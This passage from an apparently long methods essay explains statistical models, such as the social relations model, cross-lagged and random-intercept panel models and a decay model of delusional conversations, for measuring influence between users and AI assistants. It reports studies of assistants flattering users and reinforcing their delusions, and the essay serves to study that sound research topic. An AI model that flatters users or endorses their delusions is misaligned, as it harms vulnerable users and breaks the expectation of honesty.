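In the nested design each user meets only one version, so a user who drifts unusually far may drift with every assistant or may react badly to that one. The social relations model, which Kenny and Larry La Voie developed in the late 1970s, separates these possibilities using data in which each person interacts with several others. *The Social Relations Model* (Back and Kenny, 2010) gives the example of Alan, who smiles at Debby in a club. He may smile at everyone, everyone may smile at Debby, or he may smile at her more than either tendency would predict.

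Kenny (2021) notes that the social relations model cannot be used if each person belongs to only one pair, which rules out most chat logs. Researchers would have to recruit users and have each one talk to every assistant. This is an asymmetric block design, because users talk to assistants but never to each other. *The Social-Relations Model for Asymmetric-Block-Design Data* is a tutorial on fitting the model to such data in R.

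If D_ijk is the drift of user i with assistant j in conversation k, the model is

D_ijk = m + u_i + s_j + g_ij + e_ijk

The overall mean is m. The user effect u_i is how much more than average user i drifts across assistants, and the assistant effect s_j is how much more than average users drift with assistant j. The pair effect g_ij is the remaining drift specific to user i with assistant j, and e_ijk is the error in a single conversation. The literature on the model calls u_i an actor effect and s_j a partner effect, but these are easily confused with the coefficients of the actor-partner model, which describe the effects of a measured trait. The effects u_i and s_j are average tendencies that can be estimated without explaining them.

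Suppose that three users each talk once to three assistants, and their belief in a doubtful idea changes as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Assistant P | Assistant Q | Assistant R | User's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beekeeper | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Teacher | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Nurse | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Assistant's average | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The beekeeper's average is one point above the overall mean of 1, and so is assistant P's. Together these predict a drift of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 for the beekeeper with P. The actual drift was 4. The extra point could be a pair effect, if P's style of praise suits the beekeeper, or it could be chance variation in one conversation. Back and Kenny explain that separating the two requires at least two observations per pair.

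To see how repeats help, suppose that many users each have two conversations with each of six assistants, and that drift has a variance of 2.0 across all the conversations. The researchers then work out how closely drifts go together in conversations that have something in common:

| What two conversations have in common | Covariance of their drifts | Components it contains |
|---|---|---|
| The user only | 0.4 | User |
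| The assistant only | 0.2 | Assistant |
| Both the user and the assistant | 1.2 | User, assistant and pair |

The pair component is 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the error is 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8. Dividing by the total variance gives shares of 20% for users, 10% for assistants, 30% for pairs and 40% for error. If each pair had talked only once, the pair and error shares could not have been separated, and readers might have interpreted the combined 70% as either a pair effect or noise.

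Studies of people often contain such a block. In *Methods and Software for the Multilevel Social Relations Model*, Koster, Leckie and colleagues (2019) analysed who asks whom for advice among 33 employees of a technology firm. Employees differed more in how often colleagues named them as advisers (a variance of 1.03) than in how many advisers they named (0.33). About 43% of the variance was specific to particular pairs, but that figure includes error because each employee answered only once about each colleague.

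### What the shares leave out

The shares measure differences between conversations, so they don't capture influence that is the same in all of them. If all six assistants flatter everyone equally and add three points to every user's conviction, those points are included in m, and the assistants' share of the variance is zero. To find such an effect, researchers need to compare these users with users who talked to no assistant, or to one that does not flatter. The shares also depend on which users and assistants took part. The assistant component will probably be smaller for six versions from one company than for a set that includes a deliberately sycophantic assistant.

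A large user share is similarly hard to interpret. It may mean that some users talk themselves into things, or that some are more easily moved by whatever an assistant writes. Both kinds of user would drift further than average with every assistant, so the model gives them the same u_i.

Precision is also a problem, especially for the assistants. Kenny, in *Mathematics of the SRM*, describes the actors and partners as samples from a population whose variance is the quantity of interest, and six assistants are a very small sample. If 60 users took part in the invented study and all the effects were normally distributed, an estimate of 0.2 for the assistant component would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 1.3. For the user component of 0.4, the interval would be about 0.24 to 0.68. With so few assistants, comparing them by name is often more sensible than estimating how much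 assistants in general vary.

### Why people are hard to measure twice

The pair's second conversation should be independent of the first, but with people it never fully is. If assistant P called the beekeeper's idea brilliant on Monday, the beekeeper starts Wednesday's conversation with more conviction and perhaps more trust in P. Part of the chance error in Monday's score then carries over into Wednesday's. In the invented study, a correlation of 0.25 between the errors of a pair's two conversations would raise their covariance by 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, which would raise the estimated pair component from 0.6 to 0.8. Carry-over can also lower the estimate. A user who has nearly reached the top of the scale has little room to rise again, and a correlation of −0.25 would reduce the estimate to 0.4.

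This calculation assumes that the effect stays with one assistant. If the beekeeper's new confidence carries over to conversations with every other assistant, it also raises the covariance between those conversations and becomes part of the user component.

Putting the conversations in random order spreads carry-over more evenly among the assistants but doesn't remove it. Using a new topic for each conversation prevents the user from starting with a belief that an earlier assistant strengthened. But some topics produce more drift than others, so the model needs a term for topic. Trust in a particular assistant can also survive a change of topic. Researchers could leave a long gap between conversations, but the pair effect may change in the meantime. Kenny (2021), reviewing studies of how people see each other, reports that among people who met for an hour on four successive days, pair effects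 had a day-to-day stability of 0.76, compared with 0.98 for the general impression a person made on everyone. In another study, the stability of pair effects over nearly six months was only 0.28. If users' reactions to assistants are equally changeable, a gap long enough to remove carry-over would also remove much of the pair effect.

The problem largely disappears for the assistant's own drift, because researchers can take an assistant with no stored memory, rerun it from the same opening, and measure the error directly. The user's turns in those reruns have to come from a recording or a simulated user.

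If researchers score the drift of both speakers, they can also test whether the pair effects match, meaning that when a user gets unusually carried away with P, P also gets unusually carried away with that user. Kenny describes a study of mimicry by Salazar Kämpf, Liebermann and colleagues, in which strangers in groups of four to six had five-minute conversations with one another. Pair effects made up 55% of the variance in mimicry, and the two partners' pair effects were strongly correlated, at 0.75.

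Figures from human pairs may not apply to language models. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) fitted the same model of joint decisions to people and to agents running on Llama-3.3-70B, each with an assigned persona. In that model, the weight that a decision-maker gives to the partner was zero or negative for 41.8% of the agents, compared with 22.3% of the people.

### Applications to chatbots

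No published study appears to have fitted either the actor-partner model or the social relations model to pairs of users and AI assistants. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review based on research into close relationships, accepts that humans and chatbots can influence each other and calls for research on the characteristics of users, chatbots and their interactions. These three correspond closely to the user, assistant and pair terms.

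Neither of the closest studies examines pairs made up of a user and an assistant. Jiang, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolded Vulnerability*, randomly assigned 36 couples to one of three versions of a chatbot that guided a conversation between the partners. Couples reported greater closeness afterwards only with the version that also prompted them to support each other. The study rightly varied the chatbot's version at random, but each pair consisted of two humans. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) studies networks of language-model agents, with no humans. It divides the variance in each agent's influence on its neighbours among the agent, the network and the statement under discussion, with no term for particular pairs. An agent share near zero would mean that the agents are interchangeable as sources of influence.

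An older study comes closer, since it measured both sides of conversations between people and a chatbot. *I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other* (Croes, Antheunis and colleagues, 2022) used data from 118 people who each talked seven times over three weeks to Mitsuku, a chatbot dating from 2005 and now called Kuki. The researchers picked 60 participants at random, coded all 420 of their conversations, and calculated how often each party's utterances asked a question and how often they revealed something personal. Mitsuku asked more questions than users (28% of utterances against 21%), and users disclosed slightly more than Mitsuku (25% against 23%).

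The team then predicted the users' behaviour in each conversation from Mitsuku's, with a separate baseline for each user. In conversations where the share of questions among Mitsuku's utterances was ten percentage points higher, the users' share of disclosures was about five points higher. When Mitsuku's questions were more intimate, users' disclosures tended to be more intimate too. Mitsuku's own disclosures did not significantly predict how often users disclosed something in return. None of these associations changed significantly over the seven conversations, so there was no sign of influence building up.

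This is half of an actor-partner model, because it has partner effects on the user but no equation for Mitsuku's behaviour and no actor effect of the user's earlier disclosures. Some of the association between questions and disclosures is expected in any conversation, because answering a question such as "Where do you live?" means disclosing something. With one score per conversation, the analysis also can't show whether the questions or the disclosures came first. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, so Mitsuku can have asked one user more questions than another only because of what they wrote or by chance. Some of its questions followed up on things users had just revealed, and a talkative user may have given it more to ask about. Croes and colleagues acknowledge that a turn-by-turn analysis would give a more detailed picture of who adapted to whom.

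## Cross-lagged models: whose change comes first

If an assistant's enthusiasm tends to rise before the user's does, that is some evidence that the assistant influenced the user. Researchers can test for this ordering with cross-lagged models, which adapt the two actor-partner equations to predict each party's later score from both parties' earlier scores. Psychologists have mostly fitted these models to surveys that ask the same people the same questions every few months or years. Each round of the survey is called a wave.

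To get something similar from chats, researchers could divide many long conversations between beekeepers and assistants into blocks of ten exchanges, and average each speaker's enthusiasm within each block. If U_t is the user's average in block t and A_t is the assistant's, the cross-lagged panel model is

U_t = c_U + s_U·U_{t−1} + x_U·A_{t−1} + e_U

A_t = c_A + s_A·A_{t−1} + x_A·U_{t−1} + e_A

The coefficients s_U and s_A measure self-influence, and x_U and x_A are the cross-lagged effects. If two users had the same score in the last block but their assistants' scores differed by one point, the model predicts that the users' next scores will differ by x_U. The constants and errors work as in the actor-partner model.

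Suppose that the estimates are as follows (all the numbers are invented):

user now = 1.0 + 0.6 × user before + 0.2 × assistant before

assistant now = 2.0 + 0.3 × assistant before + 0.4 × user before

A beekeeper who scored 4 while the assistant scored 6 should score 1.0 + 2.4 + 1.2 = 4.6 in the next block. If the assistant had scored 8 instead, the prediction would be 0.4 higher, at 5.0. One block later, the gap between the two predictions is still 0.36. The beekeeper's carry-over accounts for 0.24 of that gap, and the other 0.12 comes from the assistant, which is still somewhat more enthusiastic than if it had scored 6.

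In these equations, a one-point change in the user's score has twice as much effect on the assistant as a one-point change in the assistant's score has on the user. The ratio can change when the effects are standardised. If users' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 and assistants' scores a standard deviation of 1, the standardised effects are 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 on the assistant and 0.2 / 1.5 = 0.13 on the user, a ratio of 4.5. Researchers who want to report which party has more influence therefore have to decide whether it is fairer to compare one-point changes or changes of one standard deviation.

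### Granger causality

A cross-lagged effect is closely related to Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger. One series Granger-causes another if its past improves the prediction of the other beyond what the other's own past already predicts. To test this for the assistant's effect on the user, a researcher predicts the user's scores from the user's earlier scores alone, then adds the assistant's earlier scores. If the variance of the prediction errors falls from 1.00 to 0.90, the assistant's past has removed 10% of it. (Transfer entropy, a measure from information theory, extends the idea to relations that are not linear.)

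Despite the name, this is a statement about prediction. A falling barometer helps to predict rain even for someone who knows when it last rained, but it doesn't cause the rain. Mehta and colleagues describe dependence over time as necessary but not sufficient for causal influence. They used it instead of an experiment because they considered it unethical to expose people to a chatbot's delusional replies.

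A cross-lagged model can also miss real influence. Suppose an assistant always replies with exactly one point more enthusiasm than the user just showed. Its past scores can then be calculated from the user's past scores, so adding them cannot improve the prediction of the user's next score, even if the assistant's replies are what keeps the user's enthusiasm rising. Influence is harder to detect with this method the more closely the assistant mirrors the user. Researchers need replies that vary for reasons other than the user's last message, such as chance in sampling or a change of system prompt.

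Controlling for a speaker's own past can change the result considerably. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 34 finance professionals work on a company valuation with GPT-4o. They estimated from the text how much avoidable mental effort each message demanded, for example because its information was disorganised or scattered. An assistant's reply seemed to affect the user's next prompt slightly (a coefficient of 0.09), but the effect disappeared once the team controlled for the user's own earlier prompts. Disorganised prompts did have a modest effect on the replies. Mostly, each speaker's messages stayed about as demanding as that speaker's earlier ones.

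The effects were more even for emotional tone. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) had 334 people each hold three five-minute conversations with a chatbot, on topics such as gratitude, depression and hurt feelings. A language model rated the sentiment of every message from 0 to 10, and the cross-lagged effect was 0.35 in each direction. But both sides are likely to be more cheerful throughout a conversation about gratitude than throughout one about hurt feelings. Such lasting differences can produce cross-lagged effects by themselves unless the cross-lagged model accounts for them.

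### Lasting differences that look like influence

Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed that stable differences between people can distort the model's estimates. The estimates may show influence where there is none, point to the wrong party as the stronger influence, or have the wrong sign.

The model fails to separate within-person from between-person relations. *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* illustrates the difference with exercise. People who exercise regularly have fewer heart attacks than people who don't (a between-person relation), but a bout of intense exercise can trigger a heart attack in some people (a within-person relation). In a chat, the between-person question is whether users with enthusiastic assistants are more enthusiastic than other users. The within-person question is whether a user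 becomes more enthusiastic than usual after the assistant has been more enthusiastic than usual.

A simple case shows how the first can pass for the second. Suppose that neither speaker influences the other at all. Each has a fixed level of enthusiasm, plus random variation from block to block, but excitable users have told their assistants to be lively, so the fixed levels go together. With all scores standardised, the model will estimate the assistant's effect on the user as

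c(1 − r_U) / (1 − c²)

Here r_U is the correlation between a user's scores in two blocks, and c is the correlation between the user's scores and the assistant's. For the user's effect on the assistant, r_A replaces r_U.

Suppose the fixed levels correlate at 0.8 and account for 80% of the variance in users' scores and 40% in assistants' scores. Then r_U is 0.8, r_A is 0.4 and c is 0.8 × √(0.8 × 0.4) = 0.45. The model gives an effect of 0.11 on the user and 0.34 on the assistant, when both should be zero. A reader would also conclude that the user was the stronger influence, when the only difference between the speakers is that the assistant's scores fluctuate more.

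As with noisy ratings, this happens because the regression controls for one earlier score, which measures a user's fixed level imperfectly.

The choice of model also affects results from real data. *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* compares models using a six-wave survey that asked 4,671 adolescents in Minnesota how much smoking they saw in films and how much they smoked. The cross-lagged effects differed in size, sign and significance depending on whether the model allowed for stable differences between the adolescents. The model that allowed for these differences fitted the data better.

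### The random-intercept model

The solution that Hamaker and colleagues proposed is the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. It divides each score into three parts:

U_it = m_t + I_i + u_it

The average for everyone in block t is m_t. The random intercept I_i is how far user i usually stands above or below that average, and u_it is the user's departure from their own usual level in this block. If the average user scores 5 in block 3 and the beekeeper usually scores 2 points above average, the model expects 7. A score of 8 is then a departure of +1. The assistant's scores are divided in the same way, with a_it for the departures, and the cross-lagged equations apply to the departures only:

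u_it = s_U·u_{i,t−1} + x_U·a_{i,t−1} + e_U

a_it = s_A·a_{i,t−1} + x_A·u_{i,t−1} + e_A

The coefficient x_U is now a within-person effect. It predicts how far the beekeeper will rise above their usual level after the assistant has been one point above its own.

This model needs at least three waves. Two waves of two variables give four scores per pair, which have ten variances and covariances. The older model already uses all ten: three for the starting scores, four for the coefficients and three for the errors. Random intercepts add two variances and a covariance, making thirteen unknowns. Three waves give 21 variances and covariances for 20 unknowns, which is barely enough to estimate the model. The third wave makes this possible because a fixed difference between people contributes as much to the correlation between waves 1 and 3 as to the correlation between waves 1 and 2, whereas carry-over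 normally fades.

Many studies have too few waves for this. *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* cites a review of 270 studies of two-way influence, of which 106 (39%) had only two waves. Adding a term for measurement error raises the minimum to four waves, and stable estimates may require around ten. A single long chat, by contrast, can supply dozens of measurements.

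The intercepts matter more when the measured property is more stable. In a study of Tokyo teenagers reported in the same article, stable differences made up about 75% of the variance in body mass index at age 10, but only about 25% of the variance in depressive symptoms. We can't know in advance which of these a user's enthusiasm for a theory about bees will resemble.

### The case for the older model

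Some researchers still defend the older model because many psychological theories are about longer-lasting differences between people, as *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* (Hamaker, 2023) reports. For example, a regulator might reasonably want to know whether people with flattering assistants end up more certain of their ideas than other people. An estimate of how one unusually flattering reply affects the next message doesn't answer that question.

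This objection is especially relevant to drift, which is a lasting change by definition. Suppose the assistant's early praise permanently raises some beekeepers' enthusiasm by two points, and the measurements begin just afterwards. These users will score two points above the others in every block, so the model will treat the difference as part of their usual level. It may then show no influence, although the assistant caused the whole difference. The model also misses changes that everyone shares. If every user's enthusiasm rises steadily from 3 to 6, the average m_t rises with it, and nobody departs from that average. The older model also misses shared changes when each wave has its own constant.

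Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2024), in *A note on the occurrence of the illusory between-person component*, discuss the related risk that the random-intercept model can find stable differences where none exist. In chats, this could happen when conviction changes slowly relative to the length of the conversation. It may look like a fixed trait over 20 messages, but it would not over 400.

The older model's estimates are still not trustworthy. Lucas (2023), in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, ran simulations with realistic assumptions and found that the older model was very likely to report effects that did not exist and sometimes underestimated real ones. That bias remains even when researchers want to know about lasting differences. *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* replies to Lucas that researchers can often measure the likely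 confounders and control for them directly instead. In chats, this is easier for the assistant's stable traits, which are often on record, than for the user's.

Rohrer and Murayama (2023) advise researchers to define the effect they want to estimate before choosing a model. A researcher studying the effect of one warmer reply has good reason to look at departures from the usual level. To estimate the effect of a month with a warmer assistant, the researcher would need measurements from before the month began, and preferably users randomly assigned to their assistants.

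### Many turns per person

With dozens of messages from each user, researchers can let the coefficients differ between users as well as the usual levels. Dynamic structural equation models do this. A version for the user's side of a chat is

U_it = μ_i + φ_i·(U_{i,t−1} − μ_i) + β_i·(A_{i,t−1} − α_i) + e_it

where μ_i is the usual level of user i and α_i is the usual level of that user's assistant. *What's in a Day?*, a guide to analysing people's moods over the course of a day, presents the version without the assistant and calls φ_i "inertia". After a message two points above their usual level, a beekeeper with an inertia of 0.7 should still be 1.4 points above it in the next message, while a teacher with an inertia of 0.2 should be only 0.4 above. The coefficient β_i is the assistant's effect on that particular user. A separate estimate for each user would be very imprecise, so the model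 assumes that the coefficients vary around a common average and estimates the average and the spread.

A tempting shortcut is to calculate each user's average score and subtract it before fitting the regression. Hamaker and Grasman (2015), in *To center or not to center?*, found in simulations that this generally makes carry-over look weaker than it is. The cause is simple arithmetic. A user's deviations from their own average must add up to zero, so if one message is above the average, the others must on balance be below it. Even if a user's T messages are completely independent, the deviations of any two of them will have a correlation of

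−1 / (T − 1)

With four messages that is −0.33, so a user with no carry-over at all would seem to swing back after every high score. With 50 messages it is only −0.02. The average conversation in Heffner and colleagues' study had about 3.8 pairs of messages, far too few for this shortcut. Dynamic structural equation models avoid the shortcut by estimating the usual level along with the other coefficients, though any method will estimate it imprecisely from four messages.

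The equation also assumes that each user fluctuates around a fixed level. That is reasonable for mood over a normal week, but not for a user whose beliefs keep moving in one direction. Researchers can add a trend to the model to account for this, but if the assistant's influence produced the trend, the adjustment will also remove much of that influence from the estimate. It therefore makes sense to fit the model both with and without a trend.

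*PRISM-X* (2026), a study of assistants personalised by further training, fitted cross-lagged models to turns of real and simulated conversations. The researchers scored traits such as sycophancy and relationship seeking in both speakers' messages, in conversations with at least three user turns. They tested a separate baseline for each conversation, which explained less than 1% of the variance. This doesn't rule out lasting differences between conversations, because the earlier scores in the same equation can absorb much of any such difference. The rater, GPT-5.4, also saw the conversation up to the message it was scoring, so earlier messages may have influenced its scores (label leakage).

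### Alternating turns

When a survey measures two things at the same time, it can't show which of them changed first since the last wave. In *Can Cross-Lagged Panel Modeling Be Relied on to Establish Cross-Lagged Effects?*, Muthén and Asparouhov (2024) list six models for three waves of data, some with effects from one wave to the next, some with effects within a wave and some with both. All six fit the data equally well, so no statistical test can distinguish them. Muthén and Asparouhov conclude that cross-lagged panel modeling can't be relied on to establish effects from one wave to the next. They found that data often support a direction of influence but rarely establish its timing.

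For instance, suppose that a user's enthusiasm affects the assistant's only on the same day, with a coefficient of 0.4, and that half of the user's enthusiasm carries over to the next day. A researcher who leaves out the same-day effect will still find that the user's enthusiasm yesterday predicts the assistant's enthusiasm today, with a coefficient of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

Blocks of ten exchanges have this problem too, because each speaker has been responding to the other throughout the block. Single messages don't, because they alternate. Within an exchange there is no "same time": the user writes and then the assistant replies. If U_t and A_t are now the scores of individual messages, the equations should follow that order:

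U_t = c_U + s_U·U_{t−1} + x_U·A_{t−1} + e_U

A_t = c_A + s_A·A_{t−1} + x_A·U_t + e_A

The equation for the assistant's reply includes the user's message from the same exchange, and the equation for the user's message includes the assistant's reply from the previous exchange. PRISM-X numbers its turns this way, with the user's message first. Because the message comes before the reply, the reply can't have affected it. But the two could still share a cause, such as a topic that makes both speakers more excited as the conversation goes on.

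When some users end a chat, the data from those who stay can hide a real effect as well as show a false rise. Suppose an assistant challenges ten beekeepers. Five lose four points of enthusiasm and close the chat, while the other five don't change and carry on. The regression can only use the five who wrote another message, so it shows no effect, even though enthusiasm fell by an average of two points across all ten. Survey researchers also lose data when people drop out, but they can at least contact them again. In chats, a short question shown to everyone who closes the window would recover some of the missing scores.

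The first message of a new session also needs separate treatment. It comes one step after the last message of the old session, but the gap may have been an hour or a month. The simplest approach is to leave out pairs of messages that span two sessions. This discards some of the assistant's influence on the user, since the user's messages in the new session can depend on the old one. If the assistant has no stored memory, little of the user's influence on the assistant is lost, because its replies can't depend directly on the old session.

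### Choosing the lag

A study can only detect influence that acts at roughly the interval it measures. In the invented example of the beekeepers and their assistants, the assistant's effect on the user is 0.20 after one block. Iterating the two equations gives 0.18 after two blocks, 0.11 after four and 0.04 after eight. Researchers who scored only every eighth block would probably report that assistants don't influence users. The two directions may also need different lags, because an assistant responds to a new message at once, but a user may accept an idea only after a night's sleep. A model in which influence fades gradually doesn't require choosing a single lag.

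A Finnish study of internet use illustrates the problem. For *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness*, Marttila, Koivula and colleagues (2026) asked 753 adults how lonely they felt and how compulsively they used the internet. They repeated the survey every six months from 2021 to 2023, for six waves in total. Stable differences between people accounted for more than three quarters of the variance in each measure. The team used dynamic panel models, which control for these differences and allow for effects within a wave.

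When people's internet use was more compulsive than usual, they were also lonelier than usual in the same wave. The standardised effect of compulsive use on loneliness was 0.14, and the effect of loneliness on compulsive use was 0.12. There was no clear effect in either direction six months later. The coefficients were −0.04 for compulsive use on later loneliness and 0.04 for loneliness on later compulsive use, and neither was statistically significant. There was no clear effect at 12 months either.

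Marttila and colleagues give an example of how this could happen even if one problem caused the other. Someone starts using the internet heavily four months after the first survey and feels lonelier a month later. Both scores are higher in the second survey, at six months, so the model records a same-wave effect. They compare this to Gollob and Reichardt's example of aspirin, which has no effect on a headache within minutes, a strong effect after a few hours and little the next day.

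The same-wave results don't show whether loneliness or internet use came first. The team fitted separate sets of models for loneliness and internet use as outcomes, and an association within a wave would tend to give a positive coefficient in both, even if only one of the effects were real. The study does provide some evidence against a spiral. Very little of the loneliness carried over from one wave to the next (coefficient 0.047), so a permanent increase in internet use would eventually raise loneliness by 0.138 / (1 − 0.047) = 0.145, barely more than the immediate 0.138.

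### Surveys of AI use

Surveys that follow AI users over time have mostly measured how much people use AI or how dependent on it they feel. They can therefore help show whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or results from it, but not which replies had an effect.

*AI Technology panic—is AI Dependence Bad for Mental Health?* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice, in the spring and autumn of 2022. The questionnaire asked about anxiety, depression and signs of AI dependence, such as feeling upset when unable to use AI. Its definition of AI included voice assistants such as Siri, chatbots and social robots. Depression and anxiety in spring predicted more dependence in autumn, with standardised effects of 0.104 and 0.078 respectively. Dependence in spring did not significantly predict depression or anxiety in autumn, with an effect of 0.018 for each.

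Huang and colleagues concluded that panic about AI was unnecessary for the time being. But with two waves they could fit only the older model, so the 0.104 could arise because some adolescents are both more depressed and more dependent than others year after year. The 0.018 is uncertain for the same reason. About a quarter of the original 5,057 participants dropped out between the waves, and they differed slightly from those who stayed in anxiety, depression and dependence.

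In the more recent *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people completed at least one of the four waves, which were four months apart, and 979 completed all of them. In each wave, between 26% and 30% of participants had used chatbots for social purposes, such as conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions.

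The results depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, people who felt more isolated went on to use chatbots more, and people who used chatbots more went on to feel more isolated. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

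Measurement error could account for some of the difference. Answers to a single question are usually noisier than scores on a scale built from several, which makes a spurious effect of chatbot use more likely. But Folk and Dunn describe the broader measure as more stable, so there may also have been less change in it to detect. The findings describe changes within people only if the analysis included random intercepts, which four waves are enough to estimate. Folk and Dunn call the analyses exploratory and urge caution.

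*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a three-wave study, measured something closer to the assistant's behaviour, namely how supported students felt by chatbots. Students who felt more supported were more socially anxious at the next wave (effects of 0.161 and 0.158), and more anxious students were lonelier at the wave after that. But greater support in the second wave also predicted slightly less loneliness in the third (0.071 points less for each point of support). If both results are right, chatbot support could reduce loneliness directly while increasing it through anxiety. The article warns against reading these predictive associations as causal effects. How supported a student feels also depends on the student, not just on what the chatbot wrote.

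Path models, which estimate a chain of effects, can make the order of events look clearer than it is. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Users who had interacted intensively at the start did not have significantly lower well-being a year later, once the model accounted for their initial well-being and their use at the follow-up (a direct effect of −0.03). The indirect effect through use at the follow-up, also −0.03, was significant. Heavy users at the start tended to still be heavy users at the follow-up, and heavy users at the follow-up had lower well-being at that same time.

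The second link in that chain relies on two answers from the same survey. People whose lives had got worse during the year may have turned to their AI companions for comfort, which would produce the same indirect effect. Zhang and colleagues also found that heavier users spent less time with other people in person, which could explain their lower well-being, but they measured that time in the follow-up survey too. A third wave would let researchers test whether use at one wave predicts less time with other people at the next, and whether that in turn predicts lower well-being.

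Even a perfect estimate of the effect of use would average over very different conversations. Two beekeepers who each spend ten hours a week with an assistant get the same score for use, though one assistant may have praised the storm-warning device and the other may have asked for rainfall records. Conversations also vary when researchers assign people to an assistant, as in a four-week trial of chatbot use. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that the two parties produce a conversation jointly, which complicates the link between what researchers assign and what people experience. If survey participants shared their chat logs, as the users in Moore and colleagues' study did, researchers could replace hours of use in the equations with scores for the assistant's messages.

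## Influence that builds up and fades: a model of delusional conversations

A delusional reply may affect the user's next message strongly and later messages less and less, and several in a row may have more effect than any single one. A cross-lagged model with a single lag represents these patterns poorly. Mehta and colleagues built a model in which each delusional message adds to a running total of influence, and the total fades a little with every turn. They fitted it to 390,447 messages from the 19 users whose logs Moore and colleagues had labelled. The estimates below come from the October 2026 revision.

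Averages over whole conversations would hide this kind of pattern. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT for behaviours such as sycophancy and the reinforcement of delusions. They found that a behaviour could have nearly the same average intensity in two conversations but develop very differently from turn to turn.

### The equations

The labels are yes or no, so the model predicts the chance that a message endorses a delusion. It works in log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). A chance of 50% has log-odds of 0, a chance of 10% has log-odds of −2.2, and adding 0.69 doubles the odds. The equations for the two speakers are

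logit P(user's message endorses a delusion) = α_U + β_AU·z_AU + β_UU·z_UU

logit P(assistant's message endorses a delusion) = α_A + β_UA·z_UA + β_AA·z_AA

In each two-letter subscript, the first letter is the source of the influence and the second is the target, the speaker whose message the equation predicts. So z_AU is the built-up influence of the assistant's earlier messages on the user, and the slope β_AU converts it into log-odds. The intercepts α_U and α_A are each speaker's baseline when no influence has built up. Mehta and colleagues call the assistant's influence on the user "reinforcement" and the user's influence on the assistant "mirroring". They call the user's self-influence "entrenchment" and the assistant's "self-consistency".

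Each running total follows the same rule:

z_t = e^(−λ)·(z_{t−1} + u_t)

Here t counts the target's own messages, and the impulse u_t is the new influence since the target's last message. For self-influence, the impulse is 1 if that last message endorsed a delusion and 0 if it didn't. For cross-influence, it is the number of delusional messages the other speaker has sent since then. If the beekeeper sends three messages before the assistant replies and two of them are delusional, the impulse is 2.

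The decay rate λ sets how fast the total fades. It is often easier to think in terms of the half-life, the number of the target's turns after which half of the influence is left:

half-life = ln 2 / λ

As an illustration, suppose that an assistant endorses a delusion in its first two messages but not in its third. The published decay rate for the assistant's self-influence is 0.27, so each turn leaves e^(−0.27) = 0.763 of the total:

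- Before message 2: 0.763 × (0 + 1) = 0.76
- Before message 3: 0.763 × (0.76 + 1) = 1.35
- Before message 4: 0.763 × (1.35 + 0) = 1.03

With the published average slope of 1.25, the assistant's own past adds about 1.0, 1.7 and 1.3 log-odds to the three messages.

The slopes and intercepts differ between users, as in dynamic structural equation models, and the model estimates the mean and spread of each. But the decay rates are the same for everyone, so the model can't describe a user for whom the effect of a flattering reply fades unusually slowly. Two of the 19 users sent or received about 48% of the messages, so they probably had a large influence on the estimates of those shared rates.

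### Following one delusional message

Suppose the beekeeper writes that the bees are addressing them by name. The table shows the effect of one such message, and of one such reply from the assistant, on later messages, calculated from the average slopes. The effects are in log-odds, and the last column gives their sum over all later messages, β / (e^λ − 1).

| Path | β | λ | Target's next message | Second | Third | Total |
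|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User → assistant | 5.68 | 1.51 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 1.6 |
| Assistant → user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Assistant → assistant | 1.25 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 4.0 |

The slopes of 5.68 and 1.25 are misleading on their own because the update rule applies a turn of decay before an impulse has any effect. After that decay, the beekeeper's message adds 1.25 to the log-odds that the next reply endorses a delusion, which would raise a 10% chance to 28%. A delusional reply would raise the same chance for a user's message from 10% to 16%.

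Mehta and colleagues describe users' influence on assistants as strong but short-lived, and assistants' influence on users as longer-lasting. The comparison is accurate, but both effects fade quickly, with half-lives of 0.46 and 0.81 turns respectively. By the influenced speaker's third message, both are below 0.1 log-odds. Each speaker's influence on themselves lasts longer, with a half-life of 2.52 turns for assistants and 2.40 for users.

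An assistant's own words affect it for much longer than the user's do, even though both stay in the text it receives. This is partly because the model measures direct effects. The beekeeper's message makes a delusional reply more likely, and that reply then makes further delusional replies more likely. The model counts this second step as the assistant's self-influence, although it would not have happened without the beekeeper.

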